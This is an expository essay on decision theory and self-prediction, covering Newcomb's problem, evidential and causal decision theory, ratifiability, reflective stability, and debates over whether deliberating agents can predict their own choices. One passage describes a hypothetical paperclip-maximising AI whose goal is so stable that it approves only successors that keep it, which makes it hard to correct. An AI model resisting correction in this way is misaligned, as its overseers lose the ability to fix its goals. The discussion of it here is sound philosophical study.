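# Must an agent's choices agree with its own world model? The decision theory of self-prediction and reflective consistency

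## What it means for choices to agree with a world model

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. The agent can be a person, a company or a computer program, as long as it has beliefs, prefers some outcomes to others and can choose between actions. On the standard account, a rational choice serves the agent's preferences given its beliefs, so the agent's choices should agree with its world model. This requirement is easy to accept when the model covers only things like dice, weather and other people, but it is harder to state when the model also covers the agent. The agent then has beliefs about what it will choose, and those beliefs can change which choice looks best. Philosophers have argued over such cases since the late 1960s, and some artificial intelligence researchers have since taken them up.

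The demand that an agent's choices agree with its world model combines several requirements, and an agent can meet some of them while failing others. Distinguishing them requires a few terms.

### Credence, utility and expected utility

An *option* is something the agent can do at will, here and now. A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability, so someone with credence 0.3 in rain must have 0.7 in no rain. A *utility* is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome. A *policy* is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation, such as "take an umbrella whenever the forecast is bad". The agent's credences rest on its *world model*, its representation of how the world works, which it uses to predict what will happen. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) allows it to be a collection of beliefs and intuitions,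 a full probability distribution, or a neural network that approximates one.

To calculate an option's *expected utility*, an agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its credence that the outcome will occur if it takes the option, then adds up the products. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She assigns utility 5 to passing after a week of fun, 1 to passing after a week of study, −2 to failing after a week of fun, and −8 to failing after a week of study. Her credence that she will pass is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. Studying has expected utility 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

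One option *dominates* another if it comes out better in every state of the world, but choosing an option because it dominates is safe only where the states are independent of the options. Having fun dominates studying, since she would prefer to have had the fun both if she passes (5 against 1) and if she fails (−2 against −8). This doesn't show that she should skip studying, because studying affects whether she passes. Decision theorists agree that the states must be independent of the options, but they disagree about whether "independent" means that the option has no influence on the state or that it provides no evidence about the state.

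### Consequence predictions and self-predictions

The student's world model includes a *self-model*, the part that represents her and how she makes up her mind. Not every agent needs one. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of their own environment, begins with a man playing a video game, who can leave himself out of his model of the game. Someone acting in real life cannot, because her next action is part of the world she is trying to predict.

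An agent with a self-model makes two kinds of prediction that bear on a choice. A *consequence prediction* is a prediction of what would happen if the agent took a given option, such as "if I study, I will very likely pass". *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1981) bases its account of rational choice on consequence predictions. A person weighing a major decision asks what would happen if she performed each act she is considering, so she needs an answer even for the acts she will never perform. A *self-prediction* is a prediction of which option the agent will take, such as "I will probably go out instead".

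So "acting against one's own predictions" can mean choosing an option whose predicted consequences are worse, or doing something one didn't expect to do. Suppose the student has skipped studying before every exam for two years and has credence 0.9 that she will skip it again. If she skips, she does what she expected, but she chooses an option she values at −0.6, based on its predicted consequences, over one she values at 0.1. If she studies, she takes the better option but does what she thought unlikely. Only skipping looks like a failure of rationality. Studying counts at most slightly against her as a forecaster of her own behavior, since things with probability 0.1 happen one time in ten.

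Anyone who claims that a rational agent cannot act against its own world model therefore has to say which kind of prediction they mean. If they mean predictions about consequences, the claim is close to a definition of rational choice. The claim about self-predictions is much stronger, because it requires the agent to know itself well and never make a choice that this knowledge did not predict.

The student's self-prediction is separate from her predictions of consequences, because she learns nothing about the exam from expecting to skip that those predictions don't already include. In other cases, an agent's expectation about its own action is evidence about the state of the world, so it affects the consequences the agent predicts.

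### Newcomb's problem and the two decision theories

The standard case of this kind is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor who is right 99% of the time predicted the agent's choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if she predicted two-boxing. She has since left, and the agent knows all of this.

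| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column, so it dominates if the columns are independent of the choice. The agent's choice has no influence on the box's contents but is very good evidence about them.

*Evidential decision theory*, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is the rule to choose the option whose being chosen would be the best news. Armendt sets out Jeffrey's formula; with *A* for an option and *S* for the possible states, it comes to

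V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A & S)

Here U is the utility of an outcome, and P(S | A) is the ordinary conditional probability, P(S & A) divided by P(A): the credence the agent would have in S on learning that it had done A. Taking a dollar as one unit of utility, the values in Newcomb's problem are

- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

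An evidential agent takes one box if the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, because one-boxing then has the higher evidential value.

*Causal decision theory* is the rule to choose the option that the agent expects to bring about the best results, holding fixed whatever the choice cannot influence. In the version that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed and Gibbard and Harper developed, and which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets beside its rivals, the formula is

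U(A) = Σ P(A > S) × U(A & S)

where "A > S" abbreviates "if A were performed, S would obtain". David Lewis preferred a formula without such conditionals, Σ P(K) × U(K & A), in which each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. In Newcomb's problem the two versions agree. Write *p* for the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. Since neither option would alter the contents, *p* is the same for both:

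- one box: p × 1,000,000
- both boxes: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Whatever *p* is, two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead, and a causal agent takes both.

The formulas differ only in how the agent supposes that it takes an option. Yudkowsky and Soares, who defend a rival to both theories, illustrate the difference with a woman who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she took the $1 bill, we should suspect that she had a good reason, perhaps that a stranger nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had taken the $1 bill instead of the $100 bill, she would have been poorer. Evidential decision theory uses the first kind of supposition, and causal decision theory uses the second.

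Requiring an agent's choices to agree with its world model does not settle which option it should choose, because the model alone does not rank the options. In Newcomb's problem, two agents can have the same credences about the predictor and the same causal beliefs, yet rank the options differently because they use the model differently to predict consequences. One-boxing ranks below two-boxing if an agent considers only what its choice causes, but above it if the agent treats its choice as evidence of what the predictor did.

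The value of *p* depends on the agent's prediction of its own choice. If *q* is the agent's credence that it will one-box, then p = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q). A causal agent that has no idea what it will do (q = 0.5) values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. One that is sure it will two-box (q = 0) values them at $10,000 and $11,000. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, an agent clever enough to follow the causal argument can foresee its own conclusion, so *q* should be near zero and the agent should expect to go home with about $1,000. The agent's self-prediction shifts both values by hundreds of thousands of dollars, but the difference between them stays at $1,000.

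For an evidential agent, the values do not depend on *q* unless *q* is 0 or 1. An agent certain that it will two-box cannot calculate the value of one-boxing, because it gives one-boxing a probability of zero, which leaves the conditional probability undefined. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the theory, such an agent ignores one-boxing and two-boxes, whatever else it knows.

Philosophers still dispute which theory is right. One-boxers argue that an agent who wants money should take one box, because one-boxers nearly always leave with a million and two-boxers nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but buying the ticket didn't make them rich. They add a thought experiment, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* develops from a remark of Nozick's, in which a trusted friend has seen inside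 the opaque box and will signal which choice would pay more. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent already knows what a better-informed friend would advise. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, accused the evidential side of "an irrational policy of managing the news". In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, reported in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

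Some defenders of evidential decision theory think the conflict shrinks once the agent has a good enough self-model. Their example is a gene that causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. In the textbook's version, the utilities are 1 for smoking without cancer, 0 for neither, −9 for smoking with cancer and −10 for cancer alone, and the probability of cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstinence. Smoking then has an evidential value of −7 and abstaining −2, so an evidential agent abstains, though it is certain that abstaining does not prevent cancer. The "tickle defence" replies that a person who has noticed her own craving already has all the evidence about the gene that smoking could give her. Given the craving, smoking does not make cancer more probable, so an evidential agent can smoke. The reply works only to the extent that the agent knows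 its own motives, which is a strong assumption about people. It is even less convincing when the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does, as in some versions of Newcomb's problem.

### Three readings of "consistent under reflection"

Even if an agent has settled on a decision theory and its choices fit the predictions it draws from its model, it may not endorse those choices when it reflects on them. "Consistent under reflection" can mean at least three things, which differ in when the agent reflects and what it examines.

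**At the moment of choice.** An option is *ratifiable* if it still looks best to the agent when the agent supposes it has decided on that option. Jeffrey introduced the idea to account for the evidence that a decision itself provides. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent supposes it has decided to one-box, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full. With that probability held fixed, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If the agent supposes it has decided to two-box, the opaque box is only 1% likely to be full. Taking one box is then worth $10,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so two-boxing is the only ratifiable option.

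An option can also look best at the outset and fail the test. In a case from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an agent chooses among a red, a green and a transparent box, and a demon has filled them in the light of a prediction:

| | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

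If the agent thinks the three predictions are equally likely, red has the highest causal expected value, about £103 compared with £100 for each of the others. But an agent that has decided on red should expect the demon to have predicted it, and in that case green is worth £10 more than red.

Agreement **over time** is between the agent now and the same agent later, and it has separate requirements for beliefs and for actions. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the *Reflection principle*, which requires present credences to match those one expects to hold later. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it as P(A | pₜ(A) = x) = x, which means that, on the supposition that one's credence in A at the later time *t* will be *x*, one's credence in A now should be *x*. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, puts it more roughly as the rule that current credence should equal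 expected future credence. Someone who thinks tomorrow's news is equally likely to leave her with a credence of 0.9 or 0.3 that a strike will happen should have a credence of 0.6 today. The principle has well-known problem cases. The typical one, as van Fraassen (1995) acknowledged, resembles that of Ulysses, who expects the sirens to derange his judgement and has no reason to adopt the deranged opinion in advance.

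*Dynamic consistency*, the counterpart for action, means carrying out at each later step the plan that looked best at the start. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate its failure with a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent who values her life at $1,000,000 is dying in the desert. A driver, who detects lies with 99% accuracy, will take her to the city if she promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. While she is in the desert, her best policy is to pay when she reaches the city, but once she is there, paying gains her nothing. A causal agent therefore refuses to pay. An evidential agent also refuses, because by then the news that she had paid would only mean that she was $1,000 poorer. If she can foresee this refusal, she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her in the desert.

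This agent fails to carry out the plan she ranked highest, but she passes the other tests. Refusing is ratifiable, because it still saves her $1,000 if we suppose that she has decided to refuse. Her beliefs can also satisfy the Reflection principle, because she correctly predicts in the desert that she will not pay and still believes this in the city.

An agent can also be dynamically consistent yet choose an option that is not ratifiable. Even a causal agent that learns about Newcomb's problem before the predictor makes her prediction should want to become a one-boxer, since its disposition will influence the prediction. If it plans to one-box and does so when the boxes arrive, it has followed its plan but taken an unratifiable option. Many causal decision theorists accept the view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that cultivating the disposition to one-box can be rational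 even though the act of one-boxing is not.

**Under self-modification.** The agent may also be able to change how it decides or build a successor. It is *reflectively consistent* if it approves of its own decision rule when it could choose another. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a site for research on aligning AI with human aims, calls a decision system reflectively consistent if it can approve the construction of similar systems. *Reflective stability* is a stronger property. A feature of an agent is reflectively stable if the agent approves *only* replacements that share that feature.

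Arbital's *Reflective stability* distinguishes reflective consistency from reflective stability with the example of a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches some threshold. If the threshold is 10, the agent approves a successor that is also a satisficer and has an expected utility of 12, so it is reflectively consistent. But it also approves a successor that always maximises expected utility and has an expected utility of 15, since that exceeds the threshold too, so satisficing is not reflectively stable.

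An agent can pass the test at the moment of choice and still fail this one. The causal agent's two-boxing is ratifiable, but if it had the chance before the prediction, it would rewrite itself to one-box. The terms are used loosely, and a different entry on the Alignment Forum describes reflective inconsistency as a kind of regret, in which the agent looking back disagrees with the agent that acted. An agent can regret a choice without wanting a new decision rule, so the definition based on replacing the rule is more useful.

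### Coherence, truth and good goals

Ratifiability, the two requirements over time and the two under self-modification all concern coherence, so they compare the agent's attitudes and acts with each other and not with the world. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that one could give an agent a model on which it is playing checkers when it is playing chess. That agent could still choose the move that is best according to its model, favour the move after deciding on it, keep to its plan and endorse its decision rule, but it would lose at chess. Similarly, if the student is convinced that the examiners assign grades by tossing a coin, not studying is the best option on her own predictions. She can reflect at length on how well her beliefs, plans and choices fit together without changing her mind, because she has to look at how the examiners mark to find her mistake.

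The same goes for goals. The standard example of reflective stability is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It ordinarily approves a change to its own code only if the changed system would still pursue that goal, because any other successor would make fewer paperclips. Its goal is therefore extremely stable, which would make such a machine hard to correct.

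## Can an agent assign probabilities to its own options while deciding?

The calculations for Newcomb's problem used *q*, the agent's credence that it will take one box. This assumes that an agent can have such a credence while it is still deciding. Several philosophers and decision theorists deny this. On their view, a diner choosing between red and white wine cannot rationally think that she is 70% likely to order the red. The philosopher Isaac Levi gave the view its usual name, "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, Hájek (2016) argues against it at length and lists Wolfgang Spohn, Itzhak Gilboa, Huw Price and Jennie Louise among its other defenders.

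The ban covers only the agent's own options, and only while she is deliberating about them. The waiter may think she is 70% likely to order red. She may have thought so herself that morning, and once she has decided, she can be sure what she will order.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that an agent must regard each of her options as a serious possibility, so she cannot be certain that she will not take it. The strong thesis is that she should assign no probabilities to her options.

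The strong thesis would remove many other credences from an agent's world model, because a credence about one thing often fixes a credence about another. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, when he believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any credence that she will worry would give him the same credence that he will go to Iraq, so under the thesis he can have neither. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's credence *p* that the opaque box is full depends on *q*, so an agent without a *q* has no *p* either. Levi accepts consequences of this kind and concludes that Newcomb's problem, as usually stated, is not a proper decision problem.

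### What a bet on one's own act measures

The best-known argument for the strong thesis starts from a standard way of measuring credences. If 70 cents is the most someone would pay for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, her credence in rain is 0.7. Suppose we try this on the diner, who values dinner with red wine at $12 and dinner with white at $10. We offer her a bet that costs 60 cents and pays $1 if she orders red.

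| | Accept the bet | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Order red | $12.40 | $12.00 |
| Order white | $9.40 | $10.00 |

Her best choice is to order red and accept the bet. The same is true at any price below $1, and at exactly $1 she loses nothing by accepting. Her betting rate for red is therefore 1, however unsure she was when she opened the menu.

Bets on white give even stranger results. If the prize is $1, she will pay nothing, because white wine and a free dollar are worth only $11 to her. If the prize is $5, she will pay up to $3 and order white, and if it is $10, she will pay up to $8. These prices show only that she will switch to white for a net gain of more than $2. Read as credences, they would mean that she is 0%, 60% and 80% likely to order white. Unlike a bet on rain, which doesn't affect the weather, a bet on her own order changes what the order is worth to her. Spohn concluded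 in 1977 that an agent's readiness to bet on her own act depends on the gain and not on the odds. If credences are betting rates, she therefore has no credence about her own act.

Hájek rejects the assumption that credences are betting rates. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so, he would lie awake worrying about it and his confidence would drop. The bet would change the credence it is supposed to measure, yet he had that credence before anyone offered the bet. James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, likewise objects that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief.

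Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, raises a different objection, which Levi quotes. If the bet on red costs $1, the diner can at best break even, so she should be wary of the bet if she has any doubt that she will order red. She may be willing to order red and take the bet as a package, but this does not show that she would take the bet by itself. According to Rabinowicz, only her attitude to the bet by itself would reveal her credence.

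Levi answers that the diner cannot have such doubt while she is deliberating. Ordering red and taking the bet is one of her options only if she is sure she would carry it out once she chose it. If we offer her the bet by itself, we treat her order as outside her control, and her only options are to accept or refuse. In that situation Levi allows her a credence about what she will order, but then she is not deliberating about the wine. He denies that she has a single betting rate for both situations.

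This answer is a good reason to think that no bet offered during deliberation can reveal a credence about the choice, but the agent could still have one. Similarly, a drop of water has a temperature even if any thermometer we put in it would warm it and give the wrong reading. Levi himself says that his argument depends on equating credences with betting rates, and that an agent could coherently have credences about her options, though he calls them "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned".

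### Is an option still an option if the agent is certain not to take it?

Levi uses the result about betting rates in a further argument. He calls an option *admissible* if the principles of rational choice permit it. Suppose the restaurant also offers a shot of petrol, as Hájek's does, and that the diner prefers red wine to everything else. Levi then reasons as follows:

1. Suppose the diner has credences about her order and they work as betting rates. She must then be certain that she will choose an admissible option.
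2. Only red is admissible, so she is certain that she will not order white or petrol.
3. By the weak thesis, anything she is certain not to do is not one of her options.
4. Red is therefore her only option, and the principles of choice have nothing to rule out.

The same reasoning would apply to every choice. Levi thinks a theory of rational choice must sometimes rule something out, so he rejects the assumption that the diner has these credences.

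Hájek disputes several steps. A rational person can doubt that she is rational, or doubt that she will still be rational when the waiter arrives. Even if she is certain she will choose rationally, she may not yet know which choice is rational, and she deliberates to find out. An ideal agent who saw the answer at once would not need to deliberate.

His reply to step 3 is the strongest. We normally count an action as an option if the agent is able to do it, and a diner who is certain she will order red is still able to order white. Levi can define options more narrowly, as actions the agent's certainties do not exclude, but then the conclusion is harmless. The diner may have become certain that she will not order white because she compared the two wines and found red better. In that case, the principles of choice ruled out ordering white, and she can apply them again to check her reasoning.

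### Whether such credences have a use

Spohn's other argument does not depend on betting. To choose well, an agent needs to know what each option would lead to and how much she would like the results. The student who compared studying (0.1) with not studying (−0.6) did not use her credence of 0.9 that she would not study. Spohn infers that we could never discover such a credence from an agent's choices or preferences, so a model of her decision should not contain it. Levi agrees, because he thinks probabilities belong in deliberation only if they help to calculate expected values, and these do not.

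Hájek replies that several theories do use probabilities for the agent's own acts. Jeffrey's formula for evidential value divides by the probability of the act, although treating conditional probabilities as basic, as Hájek prefers, avoids this. A causal agent needs act probabilities whenever its act is evidence about the state of the world. In the case of the red, green and transparent boxes, an agent that expects to take red should think that the demon has probably predicted red, which makes green look better. Game theorists often assume that all the players know the probability of every player's actions, including their own. Brian Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius describe deliberation as revising credences about one's own acts.

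An agent's credences about its own options could exist even if they had no role in choice. Hájek borrows a similar case from Edward Elliott. People plainly have preferences between events they cannot influence, even though a decision maker has no use for such preferences on the standard theory. Credences also have a use outside choice, since they record how uncertain someone is.

Joyce accepts part of Spohn's point. He thinks a deliberating agent does have beliefs about what she will do, which express her partly formed intentions and which she revises as she deliberates. But he rejects any reasoning of the form "I am likely (unlikely) to A, so I should A". So the student's 0.9 is not in itself a reason to skip studying, and here Joyce agrees with Levi. A self-prediction can still matter indirectly by giving the agent evidence about something else, as it does with the demon's boxes.

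### The argument from agency

Many people accept the thesis because they think I cannot regard myself as an object and as an agent at the same time, a reason that has little to do with bets or formulas. To predict what I will do, they say, I have to regard myself as an object that outside causes push around, but to decide what to do I have to regard myself as an agent. Hájek admits that he parodies the vaguer versions of this argument. He answers that other people predict my choices all the time without denying that I make them, so I can do the same.

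Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, objects that Hájek dismisses this argument too quickly and never considers the strongest version of the thesis. She takes that version from Berislav Marušić, who focuses on things that are hard to do. Choosing a wine is easy, so predicting the choice matters little. Vavova's example is someone deciding whether to train for a marathon, who has kept 30% of her past exercise resolutions. Believing that she will succeed goes against her evidence, but if she believes that she will probably give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run. Marriage vows and decisions to stop smoking raise the same puzzle.

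Vavova compares this runner with another who always keeps her exercise resolutions but has to win a place in the race by lottery, with a 30% chance. A bookmaker could offer the same odds on both, but the runners should not treat the two cases alike, because continuing to train is up to the runner and winning the lottery is not. If the first runner treats her perseverance as a lottery draw, she makes a factual mistake and may also cause herself to fail.

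Vavova argues that deliberation complicates prediction, so that the same number plays a different role for the person deciding than for an onlooker. Vavova does not conclude that deliberation abolishes the credence. The runner can learn from the 30% that the project is difficult, which she needs to know to plan well, just as a smoker who knows how often people relapse can arrange support before quitting.

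Vavova offers two sketches of how this might work. The runner might be more confident of success than the statistics suggest, or she might treat the statistics as weaker evidence than the lottery odds. The difficulty for both is that the runner's past resolutions were also up to her, and she kept only 30% of them, so she has no obvious reason to expect better this time. Vavova's comparison makes a good case that the runner should use the 30% figure differently, but a weaker case that her estimate of success should differ from it.

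### What Liu and Price keep of the thesis

In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) defend a narrower version of the thesis. They begin with Hájek's complaint that the thesis makes credences vanish when deliberation starts and reappear when it ends. He thinks this breaks the usual rules for revising beliefs, including the Reflection principle. Suppose that this morning he has a credence of 0.5 that he will choose red tonight, and he knows that at 7 pm he will be deliberating and have no credence about that choice. His present credence then cannot match his expected future credence, as Reflection requires, because he expects to have none.

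Liu and Price think such gaps in an agent's probabilities are ordinary. They imagine a detective, Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. She found new evidence at lunch and is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to report that she is 75% confident now, and no other number is right yet. Anyone who takes time to revise a belief goes through a gap like this, and deliberation is one way of revising beliefs about what one will do.

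This shows only that people need time to think. Liu and Price trace the gap to something deeper, which philosophers call *transparency*. When someone asks me whether I believe it will rain, I normally think about the weather, not about myself. The philosopher Richard Moran extends this to action, arguing that I normally answer "What am I going to do now?" by considering what to do. Liu and Price give the example of a bed and breakfast owner who asks a guest whether he will have toast this morning and whether he expects to order it. While the guest is still choosing, he can answer the second question only by answering the first.

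Liu and Price defend the core of the thesis, which is that an agent cannot, while deliberating, also treat her choice as something to predict from evidence. She can still learn what she will do by deciding. She can also keep a record of an earlier credence, and she can carry a phone that predicts her order, because the phone is not responsible for the decision. Liu and Price think much of the dispute is verbal. The thesis is false if a stored record counts as a credence, or if a person together with her phone counts as an agent.

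### Hieronymi on certainty and decision

In *Prediction and Decision* (draft, April 2026), Hieronymi argues against the idea, which she traces to Kant, that prediction and decision belong to separate standpoints, so that an agent has to leave one to take up the other. She instead distinguishes two questions. A tennis player can ask whether she will lose the match, as anyone could ask about any player, and she answers by looking for evidence, such as her opponent's strength. She can also ask whether *to* lose the match, and she answers by considering the reasons for and against losing. If she answers yes to either question, she will expect to lose, but for different kinds of reason.

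Predicting that you will do something, however confidently, does not amount to deciding to do it. Hieronymi imagines that neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will use it to send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will walk. But to walk intentionally, you still have to decide to walk, and you will do so because something about walking seems good to you. The prediction can still be useful in deciding. For example, you might set off early because you would rather not wait for the chip to act.

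Hieronymi then argues that someone can be *certain* that they will accept a job or marry their partner, for example, and still have to make the decision. An opponent can reply that such people are certain only because they have already decided. Hieronymi grants that this could happen if they predict their choice by going over the very reasons that will persuade them, so she gives an example in which the certainty comes from someone else. Your best friend is confident that you will adopt a child. You trust her judgement completely, so you believe that you will, but the decision is momentous and you do not yet see the reasons as she says you will. You have therefore predicted your choice without making it. As you come to see the reasons for adopting, you do not have to set the prediction aside, and if anything you grow more confident that your friend knows you well.

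In a more fanciful case, you pay the neuroscientists to make sure that you decide to take a walk at 7:30 every morning. One cold morning, at about seven, you lose your resolve and decide to stay on the sofa. You remain confident that the neuroscientists will change your mind, and at 7:30 you relent and decide to go. It is hard to see why you would have to lose that confidence just before you decide.

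The friend's testimony is hard for Liu and Price to accommodate. They can accept that a phone stores the prediction because the phone is not the agent, but here the agent herself believes it. Hieronymi adds that she might even make a few plans based on it, which would make the belief more than a stored record. Still, Liu and Price may be right that someone cannot weigh her reasons and, at the same moment, calculate from those same reasons how likely she is to be persuaded, since the example does not show that she can do both.

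Hieronymi's explanation of why certainty and choice are compatible turns on the difference between an outcome that is certain and one that is *impervious* to the agent's decisions, meaning that nothing she decides will affect it. Her examples, with an ordinary choice added for comparison, fit into a table:

| | Depends on the agent's decision | Impervious to the agent's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Certain** | Marrying the partner you are sure you will marry | Dying someday |
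| **Uncertain** | Choosing a wine | A genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming a terminal illness |

It is normally unreasonable to deliberate about whether to bring about or prevent anything in the right-hand column. To deliberate, an agent has to regard the future as open in the sense that it depends on her decision, but she does not have to think that it could well turn out either way. In the case of the genetic condition, she has nothing to decide even though the outcome is uncertain. The marriage is certain, but only because her decision is certain, so it would be absurd for her to sit back and wait for it to happen.

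On this account, self-prediction goes wrong when people predict that they will do something they think they should not do. For example, a parent believes that she should let her child cry but knows from the evidence that she will give in. Often the best remedy is to change the situation. The parent can leave the child with her partner and go out, and someone who expects to put off writing a review can decline to write it. When no such strategy exists, as when an oracle tells Oedipus that he will kill his father, the best option may be to resist the prediction.

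Giving in to the prediction is not always wrong. Hieronymi discusses two cases from the philosopher Stephen White about Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. In one, Pierre reveals a friend's secret now to impress a popular crowd, because he will probably reveal it sooner or later anyway. In the other, he reveals it now because he expects that he would otherwise let it out later, when it would do far more harm. Pierre makes the same self-prediction in both cases, but only in the first does he use it as an excuse to act on a motive he should have resisted. Hieronymi reserves the charge of "bad faith" for two kinds of pretence, both taken from Jean-Paul Sartre. Some people pretend that a prediction has settled the matter without any decision of theirs. Others, like Sartre's gambler, treat a decision as if it fixed the future in advance and they did not have to keep it up. She regards most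 of the other cases as ordinary weakness of will.

### What a world model can contain about its owner

If Levi is right, an agent's world model cannot assign probabilities to its present options, or to anything else whose probability would imply probabilities for those options. The model can still contain the probability of each result given each option, which is all the student needed to compare studying with not studying. Comparing options is harder when their results depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. A causal agent in Newcomb's problem can rank two-boxing first without a credence about the opaque box, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever that box contains. It cannot rank the red box against the green one without a credence about the demon's prediction, because the ranking depends on how likely the demon is to have predicted each.

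If Hájek, Rabinowicz and Joyce are right, the model can be complete. It includes a credence about the agent's choice, which may change at every step of deliberation, and the agent has to update whatever depends on it. On Vavova's view, the model must mark which uncertain outcomes are up to the agent, since a probability of 30% alone does not distinguish the runner's willpower from the lottery. For Liu and Price, the part of the system that makes the decision lacks a credence about the choice. Another part could store a forecast of the choice, provided that the forecast does not replace the decision.

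Hieronymi's view allows the model to give the choice a probability of 1, as long as the model represents the outcome as depending on the decision. To compare options, the agent then needs to predict what would happen if it took an option it is certain not to take. Jeffrey's formula is undefined for such an option if conditional probabilities are ratios, because it requires dividing by zero. The agent could treat conditional probabilities as basic, as Hájek prefers, or use Gibbard and Harper's conditionals about what would happen if it acted differently.

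## Acting against one's own prediction

Hieronymi's walker takes the walk she was certain she would take. An agent might instead treat a prediction of its own act as a reason to do something else. A diner who hears the waiter predict that she will order red wine as usual can order white just to surprise him. It is less clear whether she could surprise herself in the same way. Philosophers have mostly started by asking whether anyone else could predict an agent determined to prove predictions wrong.

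### Scriven's contrapredictive agent

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) calls an agent *contrapredictive* if it values surprising a predictor more than the difference between its best and worst options. The diner values red $2 more than white, so she is contrapredictive if surprising the waiter is worth more than $2 to her. If she knows everything he knows about her, she can work out his prediction and order the other wine. This works better than tossing a coin, which would let him be right half the time.

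Scriven argues that nobody can rationally predict such an agent:

1. Suppose the waiter's information implies that the diner will order red, and that she will in fact do so.
2. She has the same information and enough time to reason from it, so she knows that he predicts red.
3. She is contrapredictive, so she orders white, which contradicts step 1.

The same argument works with the colours swapped. Scriven concludes that the waiter's information either contains a mistake or implies nothing about her order, and that learning more about her would not help him as long as she learned it too.

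Scriven uses an experiment to argue that the diner could defy even a forecast based on complete knowledge of her. Someone guesses aloud whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. An all-knowing predictor would have had to choose between the same two answers, so each guess has a one in two chance of matching that predictor's. After ten rounds, Scriven has defied every guess, and the chance that none of them matched is below one in a thousand, so he has almost certainly defied at least one forecast that the all-knowing predictor would have made.

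In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson object that Scriven's proof tacitly assumes that the waiter and the diner can both finish their calculations. The waiter has to work out what the diner will do, which depends on her calculation of his prediction, and she has to work out what he will predict, which depends on his calculation about her. How much calculation each needs therefore depends on how much the other does, and Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe that both can finish. If only the waiter finishes, the diner cannot learn his prediction in time to defy it, so his prediction is correct. If he cannot finish, he has to guess. So for any predictor there could be a diner who escapes him, but it does not follow that a single diner could escape every predictor.

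### Why determinism does not help the predictor

A simpler version of the paradox avoids this race by requiring the predictor to announce its forecast before the agent acts, so the agent has nothing to calculate. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. If someone enters the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and if they enter red, it flashes green. Such a box is easy to build, and it can work in a *deterministic* world, where the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. However much a predictor knows about such a world, it can't enter a correct prediction, because the box makes both possible predictions false.

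Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, explain this by comparing a predictor inside the world with an imagined observer outside it. Let P be the announced forecast and A the colour the box flashes. The laws and the initial state fix both. The outside observer can predict A without affecting the box. The predictor inside the world needs P = A, but the box's wiring makes A = not-P, so the predictor would have to solve P = not-P.

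More knowledge or faster calculation would not help the predictor. Suppose it prints "green" whenever it fails to find a correct answer. The box then flashes red, and everyone, including the predictor, can know this in advance. But the predictor cannot print "red", because the box would then flash green. Rummens and Cuypers conclude that, contrary to Scriven's claim, the information does imply what the agent will do. But a predictor whose forecast affects the agent cannot make that forecast correct.

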